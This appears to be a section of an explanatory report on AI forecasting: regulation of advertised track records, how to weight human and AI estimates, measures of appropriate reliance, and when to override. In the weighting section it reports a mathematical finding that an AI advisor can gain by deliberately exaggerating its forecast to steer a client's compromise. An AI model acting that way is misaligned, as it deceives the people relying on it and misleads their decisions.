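A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020 limits how investment advisers can advertise hypothetical performance, which includes backtests and projected returns. Advisers may advertise these figures only if they have policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely audience, and if they explain the assumptions, risks and limitations behind them.

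In its first case under this rule, in 2023, the commission penalised the adviser Titan for advertising annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had projected the strategy's first three weeks of returns over a full year. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, compounded for a year, produces that figure.

Most general-purpose AI forecasters fall outside all these rules. A chatbot that gives the chance of rain or an election result isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, a tool in certified health software or an investment adviser. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, covering documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety, but these don't require developers to publish a forecasting record. A company can usually publish no record without legal risk, though inventing one is risky because consumer law generally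 forbids false claims about accuracy.

### Cost, gaming, secrecy and new versions

Producing the forecasts need not cost much. At $8 each, which is what FutureSearch's system charged for its forecast about colds, 300 forecasts would cost $2,400. Writing clear questions and deciding the outcomes takes more work, but a small company can avoid most of it by entering a public tournament. Detailed legal requirements are more expensive. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the US health rule is meant to save software developers about $1.5 billion, though that figure covers all the rule's changes, not just those to model cards.

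A company can still game a complete record. It might answer only questions that suit its system, or enter twenty versions under different names and advertise the winner. The best protection is to have an outsider choose the questions and every entrant register its versions in advance. Even then, developers will tune their systems to the kinds of questions the tournament uses. Changing the mix of questions each season makes that harder, but it also makes scores harder to compare across seasons.

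Some forecasts are confidential, such as a bank's estimate of whether a client will default. The bank can't publish them, but it can publish a fingerprint of each one, a short code that a standard program computes from the text. Changing even one character of the forecast would change the code, so an auditor could later confirm that the bank hadn't altered it. The bank should add random text to each forecast first, because otherwise an outsider could compute the codes for likely forecasts and look for a match.

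Fingerprints alone don't stop a dishonest bank from revealing only its correct forecasts. It could register one forecast that the client will default and another that the client won't, then reveal the one that came true. The auditor therefore needs to see every forecast behind the published codes, and the public record should give the total number of forecasts.

The hardest problem is that a record can go out of date before it is long enough to prove much. Developers replace language models every few months, and a forecasting company may also change its search tool or its instructions to the model. The best protection is for the company to run the old and new versions for a while on the same new questions and publish the scores side by side. Testing the new version on old questions would be quicker, but it would be a backtest. Customers could then compare the two versions directly when the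 old one is withdrawn, though neither may have many results for long-range forecasts by then.

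## How much weight to give an AI forecast

A track record shows how large an AI's errors usually are. Someone who already has an estimate must still decide how far to move toward the AI's. Suppose the concert organiser expects to fill 60% of the seats and an AI forecasts 74%. The best compromise depends on how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The best weight for two estimates

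Let w be the weight on the AI's estimate, so that the organiser's own estimate gets 1 − w. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

w²σ_a² + (1 − w)²σ_h² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_hσ_a

Here σ_h and σ_a are the standard deviations of the human's and the AI's errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest squared error:

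w = (σ_h² − ρσ_hσ_a) ÷ (σ_h² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_hσ_a)

Suppose the organiser's errors have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the AI's have a standard deviation of 8, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight on the AI's forecast is then (144 − 48) ÷ (144 + 64 − 96), or 0.86, and the organiser should forecast that 72% of the seats will fill.

| Weight on the AI | Expected squared error | Square root, in percentage points |
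|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144 | 12.0 |
| 40% | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 76 | 8.7 |
| 65% | 66.5 | 8.2 |
| 86% | 61.7 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 64 | 8.0 |

The organiser's estimate improves on the AI's only slightly, from 64 to 61.7. Splitting the difference is worse than copying the AI.

The human estimate adds nothing when the correlation reaches σ_a ÷ σ_h, which is 0.67 here. Above that, the formula gives the AI a weight of more than 100%, which puts the combined estimate past the AI's forecast, further from the human's. Few people have records precise enough to justify this, so it is safer to use the AI's forecast unchanged.

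As with errors shared among AIs, some of the correlation comes from irreducible uncertainty. If all of it does in this example, 48 of each forecaster's squared error is unavoidable, leaving 96 of avoidable error for the organiser and 16 for the AI. The best weight on the AI is 96 ÷ (96 + 16), which is again 0.86. The unavoidable error doesn't affect this weight, so a forecaster in an unpredictable field can miss widely and still deserve most of the weight.

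Users can estimate the weight from past cases without calculating the correlation. For each case, they subtract their own forecast from the AI's forecast and from the outcome, then multiply the two differences. They then divide the sum of these products by the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) derive this rule in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* for probability forecasts scored by squared error. The estimate will be very uncertain with only a handful of cases.

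Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether adding a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one. They took 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and added forecasts from four language models without search. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than the existing forecasts' after recalibration. Even so, a weighted combination of all the sources had an error 3.35% lower than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). This was a backtest, and a smaller test on later questions showed a similar gain that could have been due to chance.

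The models deserved little weight where many people had contributed. On market and crowd questions, their combined weight averaged 3% in the quarter with the most participation and 20% in the quarter with the least. These were older models without search, so a current AI forecaster would probably deserve more. In the earlier test, an AI with search got about a third of the weight against actively traded markets.

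When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, combining it with the models' own forecasts helped about half as much. A user who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should therefore ask for its forecast before mentioning their own.

### How far people move

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how much weight people actually give to advice. In an online game, 69 participants on a university course acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then forecast again. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, so no real AI took part.

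When participants saw one source at a time, the weights that best fitted their final forecasts were 0.65 for the city's AI, 0.55 for the personal AI and 0.55 for the human expert, though the intervals around these figures overlap widely. When both AIs gave advice, the weights were 0.37 for the city's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for participants' own first forecasts. Adding a second AI therefore mainly reduced the weight on the first AI rather than on participants' own forecasts.

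These figures overstate how willing most participants were to move toward the advice, because the fitted weights depend most on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged the weight of advice across participants, they got 0.38 for the city's AI and 0.41 for the personal AI. In the seat example, a weight of about 40% would leave the organiser with a squared error of 85, when 62 was possible. But the best weight in the game depended on how good the participants and the prepared advice were, so this comparison doesn't show that participants moved too little.

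Many people also never ask for an AI's advice. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a short code within a few seconds. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it and only three obtained it every time.

The weighting formula assumes that the advisor reports its honest estimate, but an advisor may have reasons not to. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an advisor who expects a client to consult another AI can gain by exaggerating in the opposite direction, so that the client's compromise lands where the advisor wants it. A client who gives the exaggerated figure most of the weight will be misled.

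### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers often measure reliance by how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, or how often they switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, argues that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. People may agree with an AI because they reached the same answer themselves, or because they accept whatever it gives them.

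Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. On their own, Ana and Ben each get 75 right, and the AI gets 80 right. Each person's first answer matches the AI's on 65 questions, and 60 of those shared answers are right. On the other 35, the AI is right 20 times and the person 15 times.

| | Ana | Ben | Someone who always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 85 | 85 | 100 |
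| Switched when only the AI was right (out of 20) | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Kept their answer when only they were right (out of 15) | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct final answers | 87 | 71 | 80 |

Ana and Ben agree with the AI equally often, but Ana does better than the AI alone and Ben does worse than he would have without it. They differ in the shares in the second and third rows, which researchers call relative AI reliance (80% for Ana, 40% for Ben) and relative self-reliance (73% and 20%). Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the studies measured reliance this way. The method requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies.

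These measures work better for questions with a knowable answer than for forecasts, because they count following a sound forecast as overreliance whenever the less likely outcome happens. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead judges reliance by its expected payoff. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right.

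Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall in two. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Ana and Ben both followed the AI on 20 of their 35 disagreements. Someone who did so on the best 20 would have answered 95 questions correctly, so Ben's shortfall of 24 and Ana's of 8 are entirely discrimination loss. (This assumes they had enough information to tell the cases apart.)

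The two losses need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that people relied on the AI too much. They did follow it slightly too often, but this caused only a small loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less wouldn't have fixed. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgment.

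### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

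Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with results from 420 papers up to October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This comparison is slightly too strict, because picking the better performer after seeing the results rewards luck. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Still, the problem seems to persist with newer AI.

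*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test on forecasting. The researchers gave 991 people six questions about future events and a chatbot to consult. Some people had a chatbot that followed the habits of superforecasters, and others had one told to be overconfident and ignore past frequencies. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Both of the forecasting chatbots improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group.

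Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One unusual question strongly affected the results, and without it the improvements were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. The researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants would have done better by copying the assistant's forecasts.

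Newer tests are small. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 people in teams of three, some with access to a language model. Some users adopted the model's answer, some used the model to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. People chose their own style, so differences in accuracy between styles may reflect the ability of the people who chose them.

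Tiwari and colleagues found gains when they combined forecasts with a formula fitted to past results. This doesn't contradict the failures in the meta-analyses, because in most of those experiments a person decided case by case what to do with the AI's output. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who have a useful estimate of their own should combine it with the AI's using a fixed weight, and depart from that weight only for a reason they can state.

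### When to override

The best reason to override an AI is information it lacks. If a concert's headline act has privately told the organiser that it will cancel, the AI's usual accuracy is irrelevant, because its record comes from concerts that went ahead. The organiser can give the AI the news and ask for a new forecast or, if that isn't possible, adjust the AI's probability themselves. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance that the stage equipment will arrive late, which is odds of 1 to 4. The organiser then hears from a driver about a staff shortage, and thinks such news is three times as likely before a late delivery as before a punctual one. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or about a 43% chance.

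People who adjust an AI forecast can easily count the same information twice. An organiser may raise the attendance forecast because the support act is popular, when the AI has already used ticket sales that reflect the act's popularity. Information justifies an override only if it would have changed the AI's forecast.

A second reason is that the question lies outside the AI's record, so nobody knows how accurate the AI's forecast is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied when a person in that position can be sure that using the AI will help. If the AI's errors tend to offset the person's, giving the AI a small weight is sure to help on average, as long as its forecasts are known to contain at least a certain amount of information. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the person can be sure of a benefit only when the AI is informative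 enough, and their own judgment poor enough, to outweigh the shared errors.

Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.22 between GPT-5's errors and people's when both forecast the results of 43 social science experiments. They report 0.96 for ForecastBench questions, but that figure is doubtful because the human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view lowered both correlations and made the one for the experiments negative. Combining the model's new forecasts for the experiments with people's cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

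The third reason is a sign that the AI has misread the question. It may have used the wrong date, unit or place, or treated an open question as settled. Users can check by asking the AI to restate what would count as a "yes" and to name its main source. If it did misread the question, they can correct the mistake and ask again, since the AI's error doesn't show that their own number is right.

In the earlier experiments on maths scores and on language models' answers, people who overrode the model tended to do worse than it did, which is a reason for caution about overriding an AI forecast.

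Evidence from businesses is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human adjustments improved accuracy over longer periods in stable conditions. Many managers might expect the opposite, since they may feel most tempted to step in when the market is unpredictable. The paper also describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. More accurate forecasts may not increase profit if running out of bread costs more than throwing some away.

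Users can find out whether their overrides help by recording the AI's forecast, their final forecast and the reason for each change. After some months, they can compare the AI's average error with their own on the cases they changed.

### How stakes enter the decision

The best decision depends on the costs and payoffs as well as the forecast. The thresholds in the stage-cover examples follow a general rule: a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L pays on average when the chance of the loss is above C ÷ L. Byun and Wilder use the same rule for investments, where a project is worth funding if its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by its payoff.

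Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance of rain, the organiser thinks it is 50%, and past forecasts justify giving the AI's estimate 80% of the weight. The combined chance is 26%. Rain on an uncovered stage would cost £10,000, so going without a cover has an expected cost of £2,600. If hiring a cover costs £3,000, the organiser should do without it. Equal weights would have given a 35% chance and an expected cost of £3,500, so the organiser would have hired the cover.

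How much weight the organiser gives each forecast matters here only because the 30% threshold lies between them. If the cover cost £1,000, the threshold would be 10%, both forecasts would be above it, and the organiser should hire the cover whichever forecast is right. If it cost £6,000, both forecasts would be below the threshold, and the organiser should not hire it. Working out which forecast to trust, or paying for a third, is worthwhile only when it could change the decision.

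Higher stakes change the threshold for acting, but they don't make the AI's probability less accurate. If losing £10,000 would put the organiser out of business, the true harm may be more like £15,000. The threshold for hiring the £3,000 cover then falls to 20%, so the organiser should hire it at the same 26% chance of rain. Keeping the probability as it is and stating how bad the loss would be lets others check both figures. People sometimes express this caution by distrusting a reassuring forecast instead, which is less clear.

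### The case against heavy deference

The weighting formula is meant for one person making one forecast. If everyone follows it with the same AI, they lose the benefit of independent opinions. Suppose 25 organisers each forecast the seats as accurately as the organiser above, and their avoidable errors are independent of each other's and of the AI's. Each forecast has a squared error of 144, but the average of the forecasts has a squared error of only 51.8, because the avoidable errors mostly cancel out. If each organiser first moves 86% of the way to the AI's forecast, their individual errors fall to 61.7, but the error of their average rises to 59.8.

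The remedy is to collect people's forecasts before they see the AI's, then combine them. In this example, the AI's forecast should get only 19% of the weight when combined with the average of all 25 organisers' forecasts, compared with 86% when combined with one organiser's. Real people share more mistakes than these invented ones, which would raise the AI's weight. Groups that mix people and AI do seem to have an advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which mixed groups beat groups made up only of people or only of language models. The models were individually more accurate, but the people were more varied.

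The danger may also be smaller in practice than in the example. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether their assistants made people's forecasts so similar that the crowd became less accurate, and found no consistent evidence that they did. Participants chose when to consult the assistant and what to ask, which may have kept some variety in their forecasts. Forecasts might vary less among people who all read the same number on a dashboard.

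Another objection is that people who always defer to an AI will lose the skill they need to notice when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their 2026 results don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, so a gain today could hide a loss later. An organisation can guard against this by having staff forecast a sample of questions without the AI and scoring those forecasts. This takes some time, but it needn't make any decision worse if the organisation still uses the combined forecast. The scores also show whether to change the weight given to staff forecasts. If the AI remains far better than staff for years, keeping up the skill may matter mainly for when the system fails.

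The last objection concerns accountability. A patient who is refused treatment, or an employee whose hours are cut, can reasonably expect a person to answer for the decision, and "the AI said so" is a poor answer. But an official doesn't become more accountable by replacing a good forecast with a worse one. Accountability requires a named person who chose to use the system, knows its record, set the threshold for acting on its forecasts, and has the authority and time to stop a decision. Someone who must approve hundreds of recommendations an hour doesn't have time to use that authority.
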